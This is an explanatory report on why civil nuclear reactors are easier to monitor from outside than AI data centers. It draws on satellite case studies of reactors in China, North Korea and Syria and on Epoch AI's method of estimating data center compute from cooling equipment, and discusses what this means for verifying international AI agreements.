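# Why civil nuclear reactors are easier to monitor than AI data centers, and what this means for verifying AI agreements

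## Reactors, AI data centers and the meaning of verification

A nuclear power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat and turns part of that heat into electricity. An AI data center uses electricity, sometimes as much as a reactor produces, to run the chips that create and operate AI models. Governments have monitored reactors since the 1950s because some nuclear power materials and equipment can also be used to make bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programs around the world, but no comparable body inspects data centers. As AI has become more capable, researchers have begun to ask whether states could agree to limit it and check one another's compliance, and the nuclear record is an obvious place to look for guidance.

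### The reactor and its fuel

Reactor fuel consists of ceramic pellets of uranium oxide, about a centimeter across, stacked inside sealed metal tubes called fuel rods. The rods are bundled into assemblies. According to the Office of Nuclear Energy's *NUCLEAR 101* (2025), a typical assembly has more than 200 rods, and a core has a couple of hundred assemblies. In fission, a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further atoms in a self-sustaining chain reaction. In the most common designs, water around the rods slows the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going and carries off the heat. Operators insert control rods to slow the reaction and withdraw them to speed it up. The heat makes steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator.

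A nuclear power plant turns about a third of its reactor's heat into electricity and releases the rest into a river, the sea or a cooling tower, as the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview* explains. A large reactor with an electrical output of 1,000 megawatts therefore releases about 2,000 megawatts of waste heat at full power. Its core holds about 75 tonnes of uranium. Most designs have to shut down for refueling, typically every 18 months, when the operator replaces about a third of the fuel. The spent fuel comes out hot and intensely radioactive, and stays under water for months or years.

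Around the reactor lies a chain of other plants, the fuel cycle, and two of its steps matter most for weapons.

One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction in an ordinary reactor. Most reactors need fuel with 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235. Enrichment plants turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in thousands of centrifuges, which separate the two kinds of atom by their 1 percent difference in mass. The same process can enrich uranium well beyond 5 percent. The IAEA's *Inspecting the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* gives the example of a Dutch plant that is licensed to enrich only to 6 percent, although the same kind of technology can make weapons-grade uranium, above 85 percent.

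Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, compared with 19 at 5 percent enrichment and four at 20 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, estimates that uranium at 20 percent has already had about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Ordinary reactor fuel is about two thirds of the way there, by the standard formula for enrichment work. One year's fuel for a 1,000-megawatt reactor takes about 182,000 "separative work units", the industry's measure of that work, according to the World Nuclear Association. A bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes roughly 6,000 units by the same formula. A plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could therefore, in principle, make enough for about thirty bombs a year if its centrifuges were rearranged.

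The other sensitive step is reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Inside the core, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium, which also undergoes fission and supplies about a third of a typical reactor's energy, according to the IAEA (2010). The plutonium left over makes up almost 1 percent of the spent fuel. A 1,000-megawatt reactor discharges well over 200 kg of it a year. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, so a year's discharge is again around thirty bombs' worth. But the plutonium is inside fuel too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding. To extract it, reprocessing plants cut up the fuel rods and dissolve them in acid. Some countries do this to recycle the plutonium as fuel.

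Obtaining weapon-usable material is the largest technical obstacle to building a bomb, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101* ranks enrichment and reprocessing as the two most sensitive steps in the fuel cycle. A country can run reactors without doing either by buying fuel abroad and storing the spent fuel, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2018) argues is usually cheaper. The power station is the most conspicuous part of the fuel cycle, but it is usually not the part that worries inspectors most.

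### The data center and its chips

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the largest sites, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. That hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), a market Nvidia dominates, and custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Each server holds several chips, and the servers are mounted in racks. Fast network links let thousands of chips work on a single calculation. Transformers and switchgear bring in the electricity. Nearly all the power the chips draw turns into heat, which a cooling system has to remove.

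The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers, to improve its outputs. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, and the model it produces is a file. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a popular model gives a great many answers. The same chips can do both, and an operator can switch them between the two by loading different software.

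"IT power" is the maximum power a data center's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. In Epoch AI's figures, the largest known site by IT power was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts, about the output of a large reactor. The 96 sites in the dataset had a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with overhead. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

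Analysts measure computation in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. Because data centers contain many kinds of chip, analysts convert each chip's speed into H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip twice as fast as the H100 counts as two. An H100e figure is a rate, and multiplying it by time gives the total number of operations. A site with 100,000 H100e, running for 90 days at 40 percent of its peak speed, performs about 3 × 10^26 operations. People use "compute" for both the rate and the total.

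Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 946 megawatts of IT power, less than New Carlisle, in Indiana, but it has more compute, with 1.11 million H100 equivalents (H100e) against 818,000. Colossus 2 therefore has about 850 watts of IT power per H100e, compared with nearly 1,270 at New Carlisle.

### Monitoring, verification and declarations

In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft distinguishes monitoring from verification, as arms control specialists do. Monitoring is the gathering of data relevant to an obligation. Verification is a judgment, made at the political level, about whether a party is keeping that obligation. For example, taking a satellite photograph of a construction site is monitoring, while concluding that a country has broken its word is verification. Ifft adds that inspectors in the field may report an "ambiguity" but leave it to others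 to call something a "violation".

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, written in 2011 about the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, describes how monitoring leads to verification. The treaty text first defines what counts as compliance. Each state then monitors the other through inspections and through its own satellites and sensors, which treaties call national technical means. Analysts sort and compare the data, and political leaders decide what the data mean. Because the treaty text determines which facts are needed, a state can know a great deal about a rival's forces and still lack the one number that a treaty limits.

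Most verification systems begin with a declaration, a state's own list of what it has and where. A declared facility is one on that list. The IAEA calls a facility undeclared if the state had a duty to report it and did not, even if it is still under construction. A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the listed places and measuring what is there. They have no such list to work from when testing completeness, and a search that finds nothing never quite settles the matter, because they may have looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time. The IAEA's inspectors concentrated on declared sites until the discovery of a secret program in Iraq in 1991.

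Cheating can also happen inside a declared facility. Under its standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, the IAEA therefore tries to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activity anywhere else in the country. In its example of undeclared production, a state secretly puts extra uranium into an inspected reactor and later removes it, along with the plutonium that has formed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem for AI in nearly the same way. A verifier would have to check that the declared uses of compute follow the rules, that those uses account for all the computing done in known data centers, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered stock of chips.

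### The timing test

Detecting a violation is of little use if the violator already has what it wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Detection and response together must therefore take less time than the violator needs to gain its advantage.

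The IAEA's conversion times are estimates of how long a state would need to turn a given nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, on the cautious assumption that the necessary plants already exist and work.

| Material | Where a civil program is likely to have it | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium (20% or more) as metal | Rarely, mainly in research | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
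| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | Reprocessing plants, some fuel factories | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | Reactor cores, spent fuel pools | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Enrichment plants, fresh fuel | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Checking a spent fuel pool every few months may be enough to detect a diversion in time, but that schedule would be far too slow for a store of separated plutonium.

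AI has no agreed table of this kind, and the time available to detect a violation depends on what the rule forbids. If it forbids building a very large data center, there is time throughout construction. If it forbids a certain training run, detection must come before the run ends, because the violator can copy and move the finished model, and shutting down the data center afterward does not take it back. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips over multiple months, which suggests that months would be available. But larger data centers shorten that time. The run of 3 × 10^26 operations that took 90 days on 100,000 H100e would take about eight days on all of Colossus 2, at the same efficiency. If a rule forbids putting a model to some use, the violator may benefit from the first day.

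Even timely detection will not deter a state that expects no consequences. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of being caught will not stop a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains.

### Which fact does the rule need?

A nuclear power station is easy to see, and it is not hard to find out whether it is running. But IAEA safeguards are meant to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A reactor can run as announced while someone secretly removes spent fuel from its storage pool. So the claim that reactors are easier to monitor than data centers does not establish how much of the success of nuclear verification comes from the reactors' visibility and how much comes from measurements that inspectors make indoors.

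What a verifier needs to know about AI depends on the rule. A cap on the size of data centers, or on a country's total stock of chips, concerns physical objects that somebody could in principle find and count. A limit on the operations used to train a model concerns what the chips did, for how long and as part of which training run. In an example from Baker and colleagues, states might also agree that developers must test a powerful model for its usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. A verifier would then need to know which model the developer trained, what the tests found, and whether the model in use is the one tested. The difficulty is determining how much a verifier can learn about any of these facts from buildings, substations and cooling equipment, which are visible from outside.

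The nuclear comparison comes mainly from researchers who want to know whether AI agreements are feasible. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, chose nuclear arms control because it offers more than fifty years of international practice and because both fields involve nationwide inventories of items with civil and military uses, well-resourced states that may try to cheat, and secrets that the inspected party wants to protect. Baker also expected states to accept less costly and less intrusive checks for AI as long as they consider it less dangerous than nuclear weapons. A more cautious commentary in War on the Rocks argues from arms control history that each added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, so progress on one verification problem can make another worse.

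## What a nuclear reactor reveals to outside observers

A large power reactor is hard to hide mainly because of its waste heat. A reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces roughly 3,000 megawatts of heat, and the site must continuously release about 2,000 megawatts of it.

A plant on a coast or a big river usually releases this heat into the water. Pumps push cold water through the condensers, where spent steam from the turbine turns back into liquid, and the cooling water returns to the sea or river warmer. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,200 joules, so removing 2,000 megawatts with a ten-degree rise takes about 48 tonnes of water every second. Plants with less water nearby use cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates. Each kilogram that evaporates carries off about 2.4 million joules, so if evaporation removed all the heat,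 the towers would release about 0.8 tonnes of vapor a second.

### The outward signs

| Sign | What produces it | What detects it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment building | A thick concrete shell, often domed, that would hold in radioactive material after an accident | Satellite photographs, best during construction | The site probably has a power reactor, running or not |
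| Cooling towers or water outfall | The need to shed waste heat | Satellite photographs | The plant can shed a lot of heat |
| Switchyard | Transformers and lines that carry electricity to the grid | Photographs; thermal images if the equipment is warm | The site has a large grid connection, perhaps in use |
| Security perimeter | Fences, walls and guarded gates | Satellite photographs | The owner wants to keep people out |
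| Warm discharge water | Heat from the condensers | Thermal images, melted river ice | The reactor is very probably running |
| Steam | Cooling towers, or warm water meeting cold air | Photographs in the right weather | Something on the site is hot at that moment |
| Refueling outage | A shutdown to replace fuel | Repeated images, grid data | When fuel could have left the core |
| Radioactive releases | Small amounts of gas from the fuel and coolant | Air samplers | Recent fission, but seldom its source |
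| Antineutrinos | Radioactive decay of fission fragments | A large detector nearby | Whether the reactor is running, and at what power |

Several of these signs also fit a coal-fired power station, which has cooling towers, a switchyard and a fence. The containment building and the absence of a coal heap distinguish a nuclear plant. Shape alone can mislead. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives the example of a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like a reactor under construction but turned out to be for a hotel.

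Outages matter because operators must shut down an ordinary water-cooled reactor to remove fuel from its core. If the reactor has kept running, no fuel has left the core, although some may have left the storage pool. A shutdown shows only that operators had an opportunity to remove fuel. Some designs, including Canada's CANDU, can be refueled while running, so observers can't use outages to tell when fuel could have been removed.

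Radioactive gases are a weaker sign. Xenon-133, a fission product, loses half its radioactivity in about five days, so finding it in the air means fission took place recently. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization samples air around the world for radioactive xenon. But plants that make medical isotopes release far more of it than a normal power reactor does, and the wind mixes emissions from different sources.

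### Why antineutrinos need a detector nearby

Nuclear reactors emit antineutrinos, particles with no electric charge and almost no mass, which no practical shield can stop. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, or 3.2 × 10^-11 joules, so a core that produces 3,000 megawatts (3 × 10^9 joules a second) splits about 9.4 × 10^19 atoms a second. The fragments of each fission emit about six antineutrinos as they decay, so the core emits roughly 6 × 10^20 antineutrinos a second.

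Antineutrinos rarely interact with matter, so they escape any building, but nearly all of them also pass through a detector. The usual detector is a tank of hydrogen-rich liquid. Occasionally an antineutrino strikes a hydrogen nucleus and produces a positron and a neutron. The positron makes a flash of light, and a second flash follows microseconds later when another nucleus captures the neutron. At 25 meters from the core, about 7 × 10^16 antineutrinos cross each square meter every second, yet only about 4,000 to 5,000 of these reactions would occur each day in a tonne of liquid. At 25 kilometers the rate is a million times lower, so even a thousand-tonne detector would record only four or five a day. It would also have to be deep underground, because cosmic rays produce false signals.

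Antineutrino detectors work well close to a reactor. At the San Onofre power station in California, Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2008) ran a detector of about a cubic meter, 25 meters from the core. It could detect a shutdown within five hours and measure relative changes in power to a precision of 3.5 percent within a week. The PROSPECT collaboration (2018) placed a four-tonne detector 7 to 9 meters from an 85-megawatt research reactor in Tennessee, with almost nothing overhead to block cosmic rays. The collaboration could establish within two hours that the reactor was on.

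Antineutrino detectors reveal much less at long range. KamLAND, a thousand-tonne detector in a Japanese mine, was on average about 180 kilometers from the reactors that supplied its signal, and recorded 54 candidate events in its first 145 days of data. Because dozens of reactors contributed to that signal, an inspector could not have used it to tell that a particular one had stopped. Antineutrino monitoring is therefore mostly useful when the host cooperates and lets someone install a detector on its site.

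### Reading a Chinese reactor from orbit

Most outside observers have only satellite images to work with. *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec 2025, Federation of American Scientists) demonstrates the method on China's CFR-600, a sodium-cooled fast breeder reactor on the coast of Fujian province. Breeders produce more plutonium than they consume. As a recognized nuclear-weapon state, China has no obligation to let the IAEA inspect the reactor. The World Nuclear Association's *Xiapu 1* page lists the first unit's design capacity (1,500 megawatts of heat and 600 of net electricity) but leaves its operating record blank.

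Before looking at any images, Krawec asks what sodium-cooled reactors look like, when construction began and when the fuel arrived. Such reactors should have a domed or circular building 40 to 50 meters long, few entrances and a tall ventilation stack. In a half-meter-resolution image from December 2022, Krawec finds a large building near the middle of the site whose shadow has a curved edge. An earlier image, taken before the roof went on, shows the outline of the reactor vessel inside. Krawec is less certain about other structures. Four thin towers "could be" for argon, the gas that keeps air away from the sodium, and a large block connected to the reactor by a corridor is "likely" the turbine hall. Krawec knew from the start that this was a reactor site, which made the task much easier than identifying an unfamiliar building in a desert.

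It is harder to tell whether the reactor is running, and analysts have disagreed about the evidence. Kobayashi (2023), in *China's Fast Breeder Reactor Operating?*, inferred that it probably was, because a poorly defined image from October 2023 appeared to show steam above the ventilation stack. Krawec's guide casts doubt on that sign because the gases this stack vents do not usually condense into a visible plume. For the same reason, the absence of a plume would not mean that the reactor was off.

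*Water Drainage Observed at China's Fast Breeder Reactor* (Kobayashi, 2024) examines the seawater outlet, which is easier to see. The water there was calm on April 11, 2023. On July 22 a white band of churning water extended from the outlet, as it did again in October and the following February. The timing agrees with *China started operation of its first CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2023), which cites Chinese sources to report that the reactor had started at low power by the middle of 2023, with no grid connection as of October. Krawec also relies mainly on flowing water, in an image from May 2025, to conclude that at least one reactor was operating.

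Flowing water does not show how much power a reactor is producing, though. An expert whom Kobayashi consulted estimated that a reactor of this size needs about 50 tonnes of seawater a second. At full power, the CFR-600's waste heat would warm that much water by only about four degrees. An ordinary photograph cannot show whether the water has warmed by four degrees, by one, or not at all because the operator is only testing the pumps. The same expert thought the reactor had reached about half its capacity, but based that estimate on a comparison with the history of Monju, a Japanese breeder reactor.

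### Following North Korea's reactors

The Yongbyon complex in North Korea has provided a longer test, because the IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since April 2009. Its older reactor, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, makes plutonium for weapons. A newer light-water reactor has a nominal output of 100 megawatts of heat, a thirtieth of the large power reactor's 3,000.

Satellites can still show in detail when a reactor runs. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) reports eleven shutdowns of a few days each at the older reactor over about a year, and a longer one of up to 26 days in September and October 2023. Burkhard and Bridges (2025), in *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, cite the agency's later assessment that this reactor probably stopped for refueling in August 2024 and began a new cycle in mid-October.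 RFA's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) describes water still flowing from it between January and April 2026. These dates show how long the fuel has been in the core, but estimating how much plutonium the fuel contains also requires knowing the reactor's power.

The newer reactor shows why temperature matters. A strong outflow began in October 2023, and *North Korea's Experimental Light-Water Reactor (ELWR) is Possibly Operating* (Lewis and Schmerler) found it in 58 consecutive images over 73 days. Pump tests could have produced the same flow, but in December the river ice near the outlet melted and steam rose from the water. The IAEA (2023) took the warmth as a sign that the reactor had reached criticality, meaning a self-sustaining chain reaction, but added that it could not confirm the reactor's status without access.

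38 North, a website that specializes in North Korea, read the evidence differently. In January 2024, its *North Korea’s Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) reported warm water and a warm switchyard but only a muted heat signal from the reactor dome, and left open whether the reactor was in testing or early operation. Nearly two years later, its *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) still described the reactor as undergoing tests before it received nuclear fuel. By then, according to Burkhard and Bridges, the IAEA had estimated that the reactor had run for about 70 percent of the year to August 2025. The IAEA's reading seems stronger, because pumps and boilers can warm a reactor during tests but are a poor explanation for warm water over such a long period. Still, the two groups disagreed about a known reactor that both were watching closely.

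Thermal images can show directly that the water is warm. In 2021, analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, used them to conclude that the older reactor was running. The following winter, CSIS's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* showed a semicircle of open water around the reactor's discharge pipe in an otherwise frozen river.

North Korea may since have tried to suppress this kind of evidence. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2025) noted that it renovated the older reactor's walls and roof in 2025 while warm water kept flowing. In Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*, the remote-sensing analyst Bruce Songhak Chung reports that the building now appears no warmer than its surroundings. In one image from December 2025, its surface measured minus 5 to minus 6 degrees Celsius, colder than the river. Chung suspects new thermal cladding but cannot say whether its purpose was secrecy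 or saving energy. The reading is not very surprising, since a well-insulated building in freezing air should be colder than unfrozen water, and the thermal sensor on Landsat 9, the satellite Chung used, has pixels about 100 meters wide. The discharge still melted snow and ice along the river, because the reactor's heat has to be released somewhere even if the building is insulated.

Commercial satellites now pass often enough to catch most reactor shutdowns and restarts. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, the company Planet can photograph much of the Earth daily with about 200 satellites, and its competitor Vantor can return to a priority site 15 times a day. But outside monitors depend on what these companies choose to release. During the 2026 war with Iran, Planet held back images of parts of the Middle East for 14 days.

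### The reactor Syria disguised

At Yongbyon, analysts knew where to look. Syria's secret reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern desert, was harder to detect, and satellite images alone were not enough. Syria began building it around 2001 with North Korean help, and Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it started up.

American intelligence officials said in an April 2008 briefing that the Syrian reactor resembled the older one at Yongbyon, whose building has a distinctive stepped outline. They said Syria had covered that outline with extra walls and a false roof, so from above the building looked like a large plain box. *The Al Kibar Reactor* (Albright and Brannan, 2008) reported that the builders had also put part of the structure below ground and buried the water pipes to the river. There was no prominent stack, no line of pylons and little visible security. Most of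 the usual signs of a reactor were hidden or had never been there. A reactor built to make plutonium, for example, does not need a switchyard to send power to the grid.

American analysts searched images of the region after receiving intelligence about joint Syrian and North Korean work there. They found the building by 2006 but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 they identified it as a reactor from photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building during construction. These showed the steel lining of the reactor vessel and how the building had looked before it was disguised. According to *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), Israeli agents had copied photographs from a computer in the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. IAEA inspectors did not reach the site until June 2008, after Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. They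 found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

Heat might have revealed Al Kibar once it was running, but far less readily than it reveals a power station. A reactor of this type produces roughly 25 megawatts of heat. Removing that heat with a ten-degree rise in water temperature takes about 0.6 tonnes of water a second, in a river that carries hundreds of tonnes a second and rarely freezes. Analysts who already suspected the building might have found the warm patch, but looking for warm water would have been a poor way to discover the site.

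### Why enrichment plants show so little

Enrichment involves no chain reaction, so a centrifuge plant doesn't produce the fission heat or intense antineutrino emissions of a reactor. Its rotors spin in a vacuum and need little power once they are up to speed. The World Nuclear Association estimates that a modern plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit. At that rate, the 182,000 units needed to fuel a 1,000-megawatt reactor for a year take an average of about 1 megawatt, a thousandth of the reactor's output. The roughly 6,000 units needed for one bomb take about 300,000 kilowatt-hours. Spread over a year, that averages 34 kilowatts, about as much as 30 American homes use. A plant that used ten times as much energy per unit would still draw only about a third of a megawatt.

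Uranium enrichment plants used to be easier to detect from outside. The gaseous diffusion plants that centrifuges replaced were enormous and needed about fifty times as much electricity for the same amount of enrichment. Centrifuge plants also leak very little, because the uranium gas inside is below atmospheric pressure and a small hole lets air in.

Outside observers learned of Iran's two best-known enrichment plants without detecting enrichment itself. At Natanz, Iran dug two huge halls with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. An exiled opposition group named the site in August 2002, and a research group in Washington then matched it to satellite images taken before Iran covered the halls with concrete and earth. Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain near Qom, had room for only about 3,000 centrifuges. Satellites could photograph its tunnel entrances, but tunnels have many uses. Iran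 told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the United States, Britain and France revealed what their intelligence services knew. Afterward, outsiders learned what the centrifuges were producing mainly from inspectors. They were still visiting both plants regularly when the agency's head toured them in November 2024 (IAEA, 2024), but the attacks of June 2025 disrupted that access.

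Yongbyon allows a direct comparison because its reactors and enrichment plants are in the same complex and observed by the same satellites. In its 2024 report, the IAEA could count the older reactor's shutdowns but cited only "indications" that the enrichment plant was still operating. CSIS's thermal images had suggested that the plant was occupied "but not necessarily operational". For years the best outward sign of operation was a row of six cooling units beside the building. North Korea removed the last of them in 2021, and Burkhard and Bridges say it is unclear how the plant has kept its temperature steady since.

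North Korea began another building at Yongbyon in late 2024. The first clue to its purpose was its size, 117 by 45 meters, which is close to that of a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. By April 2026 it also had generators, fuel tanks and cooling units, according to CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026). The North Korean government provided firmer evidence when it published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, touring a new enrichment plant that June. State media did not give the location, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* notes. The IAEA identified the site by comparing the photographs with satellite images from the building's construction. The agency estimates that the building could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium, according to a Reuters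 story in Egypt Independent, *North Korea has built a new uranium enrichment facility*.

The next addition was an extension to an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. It was under construction from mid-September and "externally complete" by late October, according to the IAEA's account in The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Satellites can show when the exterior was finished, but not when the centrifuges inside start running.

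Large civil power reactors are visible to outside observers, but not all nuclear technology is. The designers of nuclear agreements have allowed for this difference. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on national technical means to verify SALT I, the 1972 agreement that barred new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Satellites could count those launchers because they were large structures. For civil nuclear material, states accepted inspectors, sampling, seals and cameras inside the plants.

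## What satellites and other outside evidence show about AI data centers

The largest AI data centers release heat on the scale of a power reactor. A site with 1,000 megawatts of IT power gives off roughly 1,200 to 1,400 megawatts of heat at full load, compared with about 2,000 from a reactor with the same electrical output. A data center usually blows its heat into the air through rows of fans on the roof or beside the building. Satellites can photograph those fans, and Epoch AI bases most of its estimates on them.

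### How Epoch AI finds a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually start their search for data centers with company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. For example, they learned from the press that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They then searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A search for one site sometimes turns up others. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers. If they can't find a site in the images, an address in a permit document often helps.

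Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- Cooling equipment, which usually looks like rectangular units with fans on top. AI chips use so much power in so little space that this equipment extends outside the building.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which stand in rows along the building and may have visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which in the United States is typically a gray slab with boxes and cables on it. In China it is often inside a building of its own, with only the cables showing.

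The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. It also warns that a nearby substation may serve someone else, and that analysts probably can't reliably find data centers from images alone because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI's success in Mississippi does little to weaken this point, since its researchers already knew the county and the owner.

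Once they have the location, the researchers follow construction through free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite. The images have pixels ten meters wide, which is small enough to show cleared land and finished roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a cooling unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. Two formulas then give the power of the site:

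IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Capacity per cooling unit is the most heat that one unit can remove, in megawatts. The cooling overhead is a factor somewhat above 1 that accounts for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a whole facility's power to that of its computing equipment. It normally describes average consumption, but peak PUE compares capacities. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information.

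A third formula estimates the number of chips:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip, which manufacturers usually publish. The server overhead is the ratio of an AI server's total power to the power of its AI chips. It is above 1 because servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, is the ratio of the site's IT power to the power of all its AI servers. For servers without Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses 1.74 for the two overheads combined. With that figure, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts would hold about 57,500 chips.

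Epoch AI converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their speeds in 8-bit calculations. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 of these per second.

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains that they rely on cooling because there is often little other information about a site's power, and that they can use a power estimate to work out compute and cost. But to calculate compute, they also need to know which chips are inside, and satellites can't see them. Unless someone has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of which chips the owner has been buying, assuming that chips go into use about three months after they are sold.

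### Checking the method in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates its cooling model with a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. It counts seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and uses the model to estimate their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. It then compares this estimate with a permit that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By industry convention, every three gallons a minute carries away 4,396 watts of heat, assuming the water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit in the tower. The permitted flow therefore corresponds to about 212 megawatts, within 1 percent of the model's estimate.

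However, the permit covers twice as many towers. The state environment department's draft *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (NDEE, 2025) lists 14 towers in two buildings, each handling 10,320 gallons a minute, for a total of 144,480. Seven towers would therefore handle 72,240 gallons a minute, or about 106 megawatts of cooling. Either the model overestimated this building's cooling by a factor of two, or 210.5 megawatts is the figure for both buildings and Epoch AI's caption gives the wrong number of towers.

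Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 megawatts of IT power per building. Cooling capacity of 106 megawatts is plausible for that load, but 210.5 megawatts would be more than two and a half times what the computers need. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* describes a similar site in neighboring Iowa, where three buildings total 237 megawatts, also 79 each, and the newest has seven towers. The published estimate for Omaha is therefore probably reasonable. The estimate doesn't test the cooling model, though, because the Omaha page cites the permit as a source.

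Permits can also reveal plans before there is anything to photograph. In May 2026, the land for Google's next two Omaha buildings was still empty. That July, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment issued a public notice, *Westwood Solutions LLC*, proposing to allow 24 more cooling towers at the site. Google filed its plans under the name Westwood Solutions, according to Data Center Dynamics.

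### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI calculates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 400 megawatts, that means a range of about 286 to 560 megawatts, with the true value outside that range for one site in five. If an agreement capped data centers at 500 megawatts, an estimate of 400 would not settle whether the site complied.

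The cooling model looks more accurate than this in Epoch AI's own comparisons, with estimates between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other evidence. But the researchers adjusted the model to fit some of those values, so errors at new sites could be larger. Judging by product specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

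It helps to use several kinds of evidence to estimate a data center's power. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports and others from counting chips or cooling units. Epoch AI judged 147 megawatts the most trustworthy.

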